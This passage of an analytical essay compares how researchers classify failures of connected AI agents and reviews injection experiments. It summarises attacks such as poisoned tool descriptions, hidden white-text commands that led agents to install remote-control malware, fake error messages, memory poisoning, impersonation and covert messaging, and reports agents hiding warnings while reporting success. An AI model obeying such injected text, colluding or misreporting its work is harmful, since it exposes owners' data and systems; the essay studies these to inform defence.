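The criticism seems to conflict with another passage in the same paper, which says standards such as MCP and A2A let agents coordinate seamlessly. The two statements are compatible only if "coordinate" sometimes means exchanging messages in a common format and sometimes means choosing actions that work well together. The protocols clearly help agents exchange messages, but they leave the choice of actions to the agents and to whatever software their owners add, much as email leaves a negotiation to the people writing the messages. Someone still has to supply a way to coordinate those actions, but its absence from the protocols isn't evidence that connected agents will fail.

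### The older composition problem

The idea that secure parts can form an insecure whole is much older than language-model agents. A US government report, *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, calls the task of judging a system's security from its components' properties "the composition problem". Some of the earliest formal work on this problem concerns noninterference, a property that Goguen and Meseguer introduced to protect secrets in computer systems.

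Noninterference is a security property for systems whose users are divided into a high level, who may handle secrets, and a low level, who may not. A system has the property if nothing high-level users do affects what low-level users see. The original definition covered only deterministic systems, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way. McCullough extended it to systems that may respond to the same inputs in different ways, and published *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* in 1988.

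Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) explain the extended version in *A General Theory of Security Properties*. For any possible run of the system, if some secret inputs are added or removed, another possible run must contain the changed secret inputs and look exactly the same to low-level users as the original run did. Those users then can't tell from what they see which secret inputs occurred.

Connecting two systems that each have noninterference may produce a system without it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that the combined system keeps noninterference if there is no feedback, meaning that no component's output returns to it through another component. They also found a way to connect components that preserves the property when there is feedback. An A2A conversation normally has feedback, since the purchasing agent's reply to the sales agent's question affects the sales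 agent's next message.

Some stronger properties still hold after any connection that meets the theory's basic conditions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) proved this for the perfect security property, which lets low-level activity influence high-level activity but lets no information flow the other way. Useful agents would often violate such a strict rule. For example, if the bicycle maker's stock levels are secret, the wholesaler can infer something about them from an order for 200 pairs of brake pads.

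Gong and Qian's *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, from the early 1990s, gives an example closer to the two-agent leak. In an imagined research organisation, Alice can read Bob's files but Bob can't read hers. A corporation buys the organisation. At the corporation, Diana can read the files of her boss, Charles. After the purchase, Charles gets access to Alice's files and Bob gets access to Diana's. Bob can now reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, although his own organisation forbids it.

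Each organisation's access list was secure before the purchase, and the new links created the violation. Gong and Qian proved that a computer can check such a combination efficiently, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of people and files. Finding the largest set of new links that keeps the whole secure is harder. That problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. An administrator can still get a safe result by adding links one at a time and rejecting any that causes a violation, though this may permit less sharing than the best solution.

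Gong and Qian's example also limits one of Spera's claims. Spera says the failure can't occur in a model where each capability depends on only one other, which is true if the links between capabilities are fixed in advance. In the merger, though, every link is a simple permission from one person to another, and the failure occurs because connecting the organisations adds links. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges "for decades", and presents the contribution as a precise formulation for AI agents.

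The leak between agents A and B is therefore an old kind of failure. Separate ownership isn't entirely new either, because Gong and Qian wanted each organisation to keep its autonomy. But their method assumes that an administrator or a committee can see both access lists and choose the links between them. A2A lets companies connect their agents without giving anyone a view of both lists.

### What language and adaptive agents add

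*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) argues that agent security is not just the familiar security of cloud services. One of its reasons bears directly on composition. When one conventional service calls another, the caller's credentials can specify exactly which operations it may perform, whereas an agent's effective authority also depends on instructions in ordinary language.

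The bicycle maker might tell agent A to use supplier prices when planning the sale but not to reveal them. That restriction would not appear in an access list like Gong and Qian's. To find out whether agent A follows it, a tester has to know how the model interprets "reveal". Agent A might withhold the €4 figure but tell agent B that brake pads now cost a third less than last year, which would let anyone who knew last year's price work out the new one.

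Conventional security tools can track a secret by labelling it. CaMeL, a defence by Debenedetti and colleagues that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, does this for language models. One model plans the work from the user's trusted request, and another reads untrusted material but has no tools. A separate program tracks the source of each piece of data and checks security rules before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, but it works within a system whose owner controls all these parts. Extending such protection to infrastructure shared by many agents is still an open problem.

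Agents also adapt to one another. Gong and Qian simplified their problem by assuming that access lists stay fixed, but the purchasing agent may choose a new supplier, use a different tool or reword a request after a refusal. A tester can send the purchasing agent a thousand prepared messages, and the sales agent may still write one unlike any of them. The earlier example of orders and prices pushing each other up depends on agents responding to each other in this way.

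These differences make composition harder to check, and in some cases they remove the complete list that the older methods need. They don't change the basic logic of the problem, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues go too far when they call it structurally different from everything before it. Their case is stronger as a claim about practice, because companies can now connect systems whose behaviour depends on the meaning of free-form messages, and there may be no one who can examine the combined system.

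The evidence that this has already caused new kinds of harm is limited. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they want to anticipate threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible but that have not yet been widely observed. This is a reasonable aim for designers, who can change a protocol more easily before everyone depends on it. Many of the threats they list therefore rest on simulations, experiments or comparisons with older technology.

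Their definition doesn't separate new risks from enlarged ones either. It covers threats that "emerge or are amplified" through interactions between agents. A prompt injection that one agent forwards to a hundred others meets the definition, and so does a price spiral that needs at least two agents. A supporter of the security view could accept the definition and say that most of the threats are amplified. Deciding which ones are new requires a stricter rule, such as Hammond and colleagues' 2025 proposal to exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

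## How the 2025 taxonomies define a multi-agent failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, including Schroeder de Witt, 2025) excludes any risk that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit, published the report in February 2025, two months before Google released A2A. The report therefore does not cover Agent Cards or A2A tasks, and its definitions apply to multi-agent systems in general.

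### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or completely opposed.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. Suppose the bicycle maker runs two purchasing agents, both instructed to keep the workshop supplied at the lowest cost. Both notice that brake pads are running low, but each leaves the order to the other, and the workshop runs out. Because the agents rank all outcomes in the same order, they share a best outcome, and the size of the failure is how far they fall short of it. Agents that want the same thing can still have different objectives. If agents from two rival bicycle makers each want the wholesaler's last 200 pairs of brake pads, their objectives differ because only one can have them.

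Conflict occurs among agents whose objectives only partly agree. Hammond and colleagues expect objectives like these in the vast majority of real strategic interactions. They define conflict as any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could gain without any other agent losing.

For example, suppose brake pads are worth €5 a pair to the bicycle maker and cost the wholesaler €3 a pair. A sale of 200 pairs at any price in between benefits both companies, and their combined gain is 200 × (€5 − €3) = €400. If the agents haggle for so long that the sale falls through, each company loses the €200 it would have gained at a price of €4. This counts as conflict even if both agents were polite. A sale at €4.90 gives the wholesaler €380 and the bicycle maker only €20, but it doesn't count as conflict, because any lower price would reduce the wholesaler's gain. The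 definition covers wasted gains but not unfair splits, so a sales agent could take most of the gain in every sale without causing a conflict.

If the agents' objectives are completely opposed, every gain for one is an equal loss for another. Cooperation can't benefit them all, so not cooperating doesn't count as a failure.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. If the sales agents of three competing wholesalers all keep their prices high, they are cooperating successfully at the bicycle maker's expense. Hammond and colleagues cite collusion between pricing algorithms in Germany's retail petrol market as a historical example.

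They expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing objectives that clash with what people want.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The factors overlap, and the list may be incomplete. Three of them (information asymmetries, network effects and emergent agency) are also among the four sources of non-compositionality that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues name. The table gives an invented example of each.

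| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents have private information, which can lead to miscoordination, deception or conflict | The purchasing agent hides how low its stock is, so the sales agent serves another customer first |
| Network effects | A small change to one agent or connection changes how the whole group behaves | One wrong stock figure leads to unnecessary orders at three companies |
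| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of the people who deploy agents, favours bad behaviour | Wholesalers keep whichever sales agent bluffs best |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Higher prices bring orders forward, and the orders raise prices again |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would help both sides | The sales agent can't prove it will hold a price until Friday, so the purchasing agent buys elsewhere for more |
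| Emergent agency | Harmless systems together gain a goal or ability that none has alone | One agent can write attack code but never runs code, and another runs whatever code it receives |
| Multi-agent security | Connected agents create new threats and weaknesses | An attacker takes over the courier's agent and uses it to mislead the sales agent |

Security is therefore a possible cause of failure in this scheme, not a type of failure. An attack could cause any of the three types. For example, an attacker could delete a message between the bicycle maker's two purchasing agents so that neither orders, forge an offer that ends the talks with the wholesaler, or carry secret price signals between rival sales agents.

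The report's case studies provide less support for this link. Hammond and colleagues describe 13 cases and mark the failures and risk factors that each one illustrates. They mark security as a risk factor in four. One of these, in which language models hide messages in ordinary-looking text, is also an example of collusion. The other three, including an attack that spreads from agent to agent through a network, illustrate none of the three types of failure.

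The three types of failure that Hammond and colleagues define involve agents that competently pursue their objectives. An agent that obeys an injected prompt fails because it is vulnerable, and they cover vulnerability and incompetence under the risk factors. Their report therefore includes attacks on connected agents, but such attacks usually shouldn't be classified as miscoordination or conflict.

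There was also little evidence for many of these dangers when the report appeared. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published it, acknowledged in its announcement, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics the report describes had not yet emerged.

### The single-system test

The exclusion rule is strict. For example, Hammond and colleagues leave out alignment, the general problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend, because a single system can be misaligned.

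But they also describe their subject as risks that "emerge, are much more challenging, or are qualitatively different" when there are many agents. Risks that emerge only among several agents meet the strict test, and so do most that are qualitatively different. "Much more challenging" is a matter of degree, so it also covers risks that a single agent already has and that get worse when agents are connected.

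Suppose the purchasing agent obeys the catalogue line that tells AI buyers to double their orders, and copies it into messages to ten other agents, each of which copies it to ten more. The line has then been read by 111 agents (1 + 10 + 100). Stopping the damage is much more challenging than with one agent, so the looser wording covers this case. But each of the 111 agents obeys for the same reason as the first, so the strict rule seems to exclude this case.

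A supporter of the interaction view could reply that the risk is the spread, which a lone agent can't produce. The word "essentially" allows this reply. Each side can get the answer it wants by describing the same event in more or less detail. A lone agent can have the same failure if it is described as "an agent obeyed a stranger's text", but not if it is described as "an instruction spread to 111 agents in an afternoon".

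At least some of the report's examples follow the looser wording. One is error propagation, in which mistakes that would be tolerable in one system compound across a network. The mistake could come from a single agent, but the compounding depends on the connections between agents. Error propagation can still be worth studying, but its inclusion in a report on multi-agent risks is not evidence that it is a new kind of failure.

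### What Microsoft means by "novel"

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) in April 2025. The taxonomy draws on tests of Microsoft's own agents, consultations across the company and interviews with outside developers. It classifies 27 failure modes as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing.

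A failure is novel if it is unique to agentic AI and nobody has observed it in generative AI that doesn't act as an agent, such as a simple chatbot. The announcement, Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), illustrates the novel group with failures in the communication between agents, but a failure can be novel even if it involves only one agent. In one example from Bryan and colleagues, an agent assigned to add entries to a database deletes all the old ones to make room when storage runs low.

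The "existing" group contains failures that involve several agents. In an example of lost data provenance, agents pass classified information to one another and lose the label that marks it as classified. The system then shows the information to a user who isn't allowed to see it. This closely resembles the leak of the brake-pad price through a marketing agent.

An injected instruction can count as either an existing or a novel failure. Bryan and colleagues class indirect prompt injection as existing and call it potentially the most significant failure mode for agents. Their description covers instructions from any data source an agent reads, which would include a message from another agent. But they class a multi-agent jailbreak as novel. In that attack, an attacker writes a prompt that looks harmless to a filter but causes one agent in a chain to produce a complete malicious prompt, which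 the next agent obeys. Unlike indirect prompt injection, this attack relies on an agent to produce the malicious text.

This taxonomy also lists agent impersonation as novel. For example, an attacker might add an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one with that name, and the system sends work to the impostor. Cascading error has no entry of its own, but the entry on hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, covers where an error might begin, and the entry on bias amplification covers one way it can spread.

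The most detailed attack in the paper needs only one agent to read one email, but it can affect many later conversations. Bryan and colleagues tested an email assistant that could decide for itself what to store in its memory. They sent it a message asking it to forward future replies about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored the request and obeyed it for four of ten relevant emails. When the researchers instructed it to check its memory before every reply, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%.

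Microsoft released version 2.0 of its taxonomy in June 2026 after a year of tests on deployed systems. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists seven additions, of which only inter-agent trust escalation requires several agents. In this attack, a compromised agent falsely claims an identity or permissions, and the coordinating agent accepts the claim without checking it. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy, except that ordinary language causes the confusion. The remedy is also familiar: verify identities and permissions at every step.

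That addition supports the security view, but the advice on testing gives the other side some support. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will not reveal trust escalation, and recommends attacks that run through the whole system. A company that owns the whole system can do this, but the bicycle maker would need the wholesaler's help to run such a test on the wholesaler's agents.

### When one organisation runs every agent

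Microsoft's taxonomy concentrates on attackers. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, took almost the opposite approach in July 2025. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that one organisation controls all the agents and has confirmed their identities, and they exclude adversarial scenarios. They describe six ways in which such a system can still fail:

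- In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake and others build on it.
- In a communication failure, agents misunderstand one another or lose information.
- In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- Conformity bias leads agents to agree with an error instead of checking it.
- An agent with a deficient theory of mind makes wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do.
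- Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents pursue separate goals and produce a poor result for the organisation.

Reid and colleagues distinguish more clearly than Microsoft does between interaction that makes existing failures more or less frequent and interaction that introduces new ones. Interaction can reduce failures when, for example, several agents vote on an answer and correct a mistake that one of them would have made alone.

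The researchers also chart which of the six failures affect which kinds of system, and the only one they assign to a single agent is cascading reliability failures, although their main example of a cascade involves four agents. In that example, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and the agents for purchasing, production and transport all plan for ten times the correct number of products. A single agent that did all four jobs could misread the same chart and then rely on its own wrong number at every later step.

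The other five need several agents by definition, but that doesn't show they are common or serious. Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a way a system can fail, from a risk, which also accounts for how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. They acknowledge there was little data on real failures of agent systems when they wrote.

In one of their invented examples, conflict arises inside a single company. A retailer's inventory agent tries to keep every product in stock, while its cash-flow agent tries to avoid paying for unsold goods. The cash-flow agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000. The inventory agent responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999, and the company loses its bulk discounts. Both agents have the same principal, which gave them conflicting objectives.

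The 2025 report barely covers attacks because of its assumptions. It mentions prompt injection only in a discussion of related security risks, as one way for outside data to expose sensitive information. Impersonation is not among its six failures because the report assumes that the organisation has already authenticated every agent.

The institute extended this work in August 2026 with *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which left the earlier list in place. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the report and says it was the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The report covers three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The bicycle maker and the wholesaler would be in the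 second situation if they had signed up to the rules of a shared marketplace, and in the third if their agents had found each other through A2A.

The 2026 report has a simpler scope rule than the single-system test. Reid and colleagues analyse failures that arise from interactions between two or more agents and treat single-agent failures as background. They also consider who can act on each risk. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can change any of them. When several organisations are involved, each can change only its own agents, and addressing some failures requires shared rules or public infrastructure.

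### How OWASP draws the line

OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 as the 2026 edition. The list is a guide for people who secure agents, so OWASP organizes its entries by how an attack or fault works. The list has no separate category for multi-agent failures.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, gives the clearest account of which entries cover agent-to-agent problems. A malicious goal hidden in another agent's output falls under Agent Goal Hijack, as does one hidden in an email or a PDF. Poisoned MCP tools and untrustworthy A2A Agent Cards come under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. Forged or altered messages between agents have their own entry, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. In the example given, an attacker copies a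 real agent's description, registers a fake agent with it and receives messages meant for the original.

Cascading Failures is also a separate entry. It concerns the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", according to an OWASP explanation quoted by the security company Adversa AI. According to Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a lesson for software developers, a problem that stays within one compromised agent normally belongs elsewhere on the list. But the OWASP wording covers faults that spread across agents, sessions or workflows, so a single agent that carries an error from one session to the next could qualify. A cascade also doesn't need an attacker. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and the defence agents that trust its alert shut down parts of the network.

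Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist in the launch announcement for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the listed risks are not theoretical. They name an incident for six of the ten entries, and all six incidents centre on a single assistant or agent. They name none for Insecure Inter-Agent Communication or Cascading Failures, the two entries most closely tied to connected agents. This fits the security view's claim that the best-documented failures involve one agent, though a short announcement may leave out incidents that had occurred.

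| Taxonomy | Injection passed between agents | Impersonation of an agent | Cascading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Security and network effects, both risk factors | No separate entry; closest to security | Network effects, as error propagation |
| Bryan and colleagues | Existing as indirect injection; novel as a multi-agent jailbreak | Novel | No entry |
| Reid and colleagues (2025) | Outside the six failures; a related security risk | Excluded, because all agents are authenticated | First of the six failures; also affects a lone agent |
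| OWASP | Agent Goal Hijack | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Cascading Failures |

The four taxonomies disagree mostly because they have different purposes, rather than because any of them is wrong. Microsoft's and OWASP's help companies find weaknesses, so they reasonably list dangerous attacks whether or not those attacks need a second agent. Their labels can't settle whether MCP and A2A create new kinds of failure. OWASP also has no entry for two honest agents that fail to reach a deal, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a standard case of conflict.

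### Three questions for any failure

A fairer comparison of the security view and the interaction view asks the same three questions about every failure.

The single-system test checks whether one agent could fail in the same way. It follows a fixed procedure so that neither side can choose a convenient description. The agent's tools, permissions and incoming text stay the same, but every other agent is replaced with a web page, a file or a simple tool. An attacker may write the page's contents. The failure passes the test if the agent still takes the same harmful action, but not if the harm disappears because it depended on another agent's goals or responses. Merging all the agents into one would be a worse test, since it would also remove the separate owners and clashing objectives that may have caused the failure.

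**Would securing each agent separately prevent it?** Each owner may test its own agent, restrict its permissions and filter what it sends and receives, but can't look inside anyone else's. The agent must still be able to do its job, because otherwise disconnecting it would solve every problem. The answer can differ from that to the previous question. A lone agent can drop a confidentiality label when it summarises a file, so losing a label is not unique to multi-agent systems. But if the label is lost on the way to another company, that company may follow its own standards carefully and still publish the information.

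Some failures, such as the price spiral, don't need an attacker, so login checks and injection filters are of little use against them. But a failure without an attacker isn't necessarily a multi-agent one, since a single agent can misread a chart.

If the security view is right, the answer to the first two questions will be yes for the failures that matter in practice, and the answer to the third will usually be yes too. For the interaction view to be right, there must be failures for which the answer to the first two is no. If a single agent could fail in the same way but its owner couldn't prevent the failure alone, both views are partly right, because connecting agents has made a familiar failure harder to fix.

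### An easy case

Suppose the bicycle maker's purchasing agent works alone, without A2A, and uses an MCP server that offers a tool for looking up delivery prices. The server is an ordinary program with no language model. The server's owner adds an instruction to the tool's description telling the agent's model to include the company's list of supplier prices in every request. The model follows the instruction and sends the list to the server.

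A single agent can fail in this way, since the example involves only one. Securing that agent would prevent the theft. The bicycle maker could block unapproved changes to the description or keep the price list away from the agent, both without seeing inside the server. The failure also needs an attacker, since somebody wrote the line to steal the prices.

All three answers are yes, so this is a single-agent security failure. OWASP would list it under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which also covers untrustworthy Agent Cards. Microsoft's 2026 revision covers it twice, as abuse of MCP and as a compromise of the agentic supply chain. The revision calls the supply-chain compromise novel because attackers couldn't do this until agents began reading tool descriptions from outside sources, but that doesn't make it a multi-agent failure.

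## Do models trust other agents more than other sources?

The poisoned tool description was an easy case because it involved only one agent. The case is harder if a model refuses an instruction on a web page but obeys the same instruction from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports that many models do this. If so, a hostile agent could succeed where a hostile page would fail, and the security view would lose its main argument for that case.

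### Three routes for the same malware

The researchers built simple agents that could run commands on a computer. They then tried to make each agent install malware that would give an attacker remote control, and delivered the malicious command by three routes:

- In direct injection, the agent received the command as part of a user's request.
- In the poisoned-document attack, the command was hidden as white text on a white page, and the agent retrieved the page while answering an ordinary question.
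- In the peer attack, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which ran it.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, eight of the ten models that refused the direct command carried it out for a peer agent. The latest version adds a model and tests six prompts on each route. It counts a model as vulnerable if at least one of them works, which raised all three rates.

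| Route | Vulnerable models, first version (of 17) | Vulnerable models, latest version (of 18) | Prompts that worked, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Poisoned document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Request from a peer | 82.4% | 100% | about 81% |

The 100% is the share of models that obeyed a peer at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The last column counts each prompt separately, and by that measure peer requests succeeded only about 7 percentage points more often than direct injection. In the first version the gap was 41 points. That version used a combination of wording and command that later proved the least effective of the six for direct injection. Its direct test also asked the model to judge whether the text looked malicious before running anything, which encouraged the model to refuse.

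The averages combine models that behaved very differently. The four that best resisted direct injection (Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) together obeyed about 6 of 24 direct prompts and 2 of 24 poisoned documents, but 18 of 24 requests from a peer. The other fourteen models obeyed peers slightly less often than they obeyed direct prompts. This is worrying because peer requests made the most difference for the models that were otherwise hardest to attack, although six prompts per model is a small sample.

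### What the first agent left out

The three routes differed in wording as well as in the source of the command. In the direct and document attacks, the command came with suspicious wording. One message replaced letters with numbers and demanded immediate action, and the other told the model to ignore what it knew. In the peer attack, the first agent dropped this wording and passed on only the command. The second agent may have obeyed because the request looked more ordinary, rather than because it came from another agent.

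The agents' standing instructions also differed. The second agent's instructions said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so it had been set up to carry out requests from peers. A missing safety instruction is a less likely explanation, because all three sets of instructions told the agent to work "efficiently and securely".

A fair test of substitution would keep the wording the same, either by putting the bare command in a document or by having the peer repeat the suspicious wording. Lupinacci and colleagues report neither comparison, so their experiment can't separate trust in peers from the effect of cleaner wording.

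They also tested three models with a weaker tool, replacing the general command tool with one meant only to check whether another computer responds. Direct and document attacks still worked, because the agent copied the whole malicious text into the tool. The peer attack failed, because the second agent extracted only the address it needed. With a more flexible file-search tool, the attack worked on all three models, even through a peer. The first tool's results reverse the usual order of the routes, which would be odd if models simply trusted peers more.

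### A false error message

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports attacks on three open-source frameworks for running teams of agents: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The attacks were tested with two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models. In most of these teams, an agent called the orchestrator reads the other agents' reports and decides which should act next.

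The attack begins when a user asks the team to open a file or a web page. The attacker has put a fake error message there to make it seem that the file can be read only by running it as a program. The agent that reads files reports this error to the orchestrator, which then tells another agent to run the file. Running it gives the attacker control of the computer.

Averaged over the models, the web version of this attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time across five configurations. Older injection templates succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, and direct requests to run malicious code succeeded 0% to 50% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the code when asked directly, but the web attack on it succeeded in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the configuration.

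All of these figures, including the comparison figures, come from multi-agent systems. They show that a believable error message works better than an open request, but Triedman and colleagues did not run the attack on a lone agent, so the results don't show that a team is easier to attack than one agent. A single agent that could both read and run files might make the same mistake. The researchers mention a 2024 attack with similar text on Anthropic's Computer Use, which is a single agent.

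They distinguish the attack from indirect prompt injection because it targets the reports that coordinate the team. They also call it a confused deputy problem, since the agent that reads files passes on the attacker's request as if it were its own finding. The false error message still counts as prompt injection under the broader definition used here.

Some of the runs are better evidence for the interaction view. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote the code itself, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised malicious code and put warnings in it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to be run. A lone agent can also ignore its own warning, but the warning stays in its context window, while in a team one agent may not pass it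 on to another. The bicycle maker could prevent this within its own team by stopping the whole task when any agent refuses.

### Changing only the source

Later experiments kept the text the same and varied where it came from. In *Where You Inject Matters* (October 2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues placed identical instructions in 36 kinds of location, such as emails, web pages and code files. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and counted only the attempts in which the agent read the instruction.

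GPT-5.4 obeyed instructions 2.6 times as often when they appeared in a project's documentation as when the same instructions appeared in code or data files. With one instruction, the rate was 86% in the README file, which introduces the project, and 30% in a data file. GPT-4o was most easily misled by web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most easily misled by shared documents and calendar entries.

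A model can therefore trust some sources more than others even when no second agent is present. A message from another agent could be one more trusted source, but Guo and colleagues did not test one, so their study can't show how much a model would trust it compared with the locations they did test.

In the same study, wording made a large difference. GPT-5.4 never obeyed three standard attack templates. When the researchers trained a model to write injections and put those in the same places, GPT-5.4 obeyed in 33.3% of 30 tests. That difference is larger than the 23-point gap Lupinacci and colleagues found between documents and peer agents, so cleaner wording could plausibly account for the whole gap.

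*Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) tested the same malicious instruction in different places. For models built to work as agents, it succeeded 52.5% of the time in the user's message, 49.7% in the system message (which holds the developer's standing instructions) and about 41% in a tool description. Removing the model's ability to call tools had a bigger effect, cutting the rate for the user's message to 24.3%. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) likewise found that the position of an instruction about how to do a task had a small effect and that its content mattered about four times as much.

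No published study appears to have repeated the three-route malware experiment on current models. The closest is *SwarmSafe-Delta* (November 2026), which replayed 959 partial conversations from teams of four agents. When the researchers changed only the label showing who had sent a message, the rate of safety violations fell by 0.5 percentage points to 22.2%. The confidence interval for the drop ran from −0.1 to 1.1 points, so the label may have had no effect.

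The messages themselves changed what the receiving agents did. Teams that communicated broke the rules in 21.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for a single agent with the same budget. *SwarmSafe-Delta* warns against treating this gap as an effect of using several agents, because the single agent had different information, a different role and no recommendation from another agent. A better comparison would give the single agent the same recommendation in a file.

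Other studies also find that labels have limited influence:

- *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on requests that named different senders, such as a friend. The agents acted on the requests at similar rates whoever the sender was.
- Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, marked the same statement as trusted or untrusted. When the statement conflicted with the correct action, changing the mark changed what open-weight models did in 5.4% of cases. An untrusted statement pulled the models away from the correct action about half as strongly as a trusted one, when it should not have pulled them at all.
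- *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) asked models moral questions and attributed opinions to different sources. The results suggest that an opinion attributed to the user carries more weight than one attributed to another AI, which is the opposite of special trust in peers.

None of these experiments tests the claim about malware exactly. Moral opinions differ from commands, and a relabeled message still arrives where an agent expects instructions from its team. But if models had a strong general tendency to trust other agents, changing the named sender should have made more difference than it did.

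### Role and missing context

An agent's place in the team may matter more than its peer's name. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gave two agents unequal status and had one ask the other for something unsafe. The lower-status agents complied more often. An agent whose instructions say that others call on it to complete operations is in a similar position, so some of its obedience may come from the role its developer gave it.

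A sub-agent may also see too little of the task to recognise the danger. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examined an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent always refused the test tasks when working alone, but almost never did as part of a multi-agent system. The researchers suggest that splitting the job into subtasks hides what the user wants, so the agent doesn't notice that something is wrong. Suppose a phishing email tells the bicycle maker's staff to download a script. An agent that reads the email may recognise the trick, but one told only to "run the downloaded script" has much less evidence of it.

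Rewording can also hide the danger. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gave models harmful tasks and let them delegate to a subordinate agent. GPT and Gemini models usually removed the harmful part before passing on a task, and delegated it in a harmful form only 2.04% of the time. Yet the subordinates fully carried out the harmful task in 36.73% of cases for GPT and 28.57% for Gemini. Claude, by contrast, fully complied with 20.41% of the tasks when working alone, but only 4.08% were fully carried out when it could delegate, so a model can also keep the agents below it from carrying out harmful tasks.

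Agents also obey human strangers. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who did not own them, and one gave records of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry. If an agent obeys almost anyone, its obedience to another agent isn't evidence that it trusts agents more than other sources.

### One model's gap or a failure between agents?

If future tests showed that a model obeys a bare command from a peer but refuses the same words in a document, the failure would depend on the channel and would not require a second language model. A short script that sends fixed messages through the A2A connection would look like a peer to the model and should get the same response. The single-system test allows either a document or a simple tool, such as this script, to replace the peer. Using a document would remove the harm, which would support the interaction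 view, but using the script should leave the harm in place.

The owner could then find the weakness by testing one agent. The bicycle maker, for example, could send its purchasing agent a thousand commands labelled as coming from other agents and count how many it obeyed. A developer could use the same messages to train the model to refuse. Trust in peers would therefore be a weakness in a single model that appears only when it receives messages that seem to come from a peer, and developers could fix it without examining any other agent.

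The usual training leaves room for such a gap. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources in case their instructions conflict. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which the developer's system instructions come first, then the user's, then those in third-party content such as web pages. A fellow agent doesn't fit neatly into any of these ranks. If the bicycle maker's planning agent passes on an order from the company's owner, the purchasing agent should treat it much like a user's request, but it should treat a request from the wholesaler's sales agent as third-party content.

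The developer of the receiving agent has to make this distinction. If the developer gives every peer message the user's role, a model that follows its training will obey them all. This is a software design mistake that better training alone would not correct. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement as typical, with sub-agents carrying out an orchestrator's instructions without independently checking them.

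Missing context is harder for one developer to fix alone. An agent that receives a harmless-looking part of a harmful task may have no reason to refuse it, however well its developer trained it. A company that owns all the agents can give each one the original request or have the orchestrator check the plan, but an agent that receives its part from another company may never see the rest of the task. As an explanation for the high rates of obedience, missing context supports the interaction view better than special trust in peers does.

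### Do defences for single agents cover peers?

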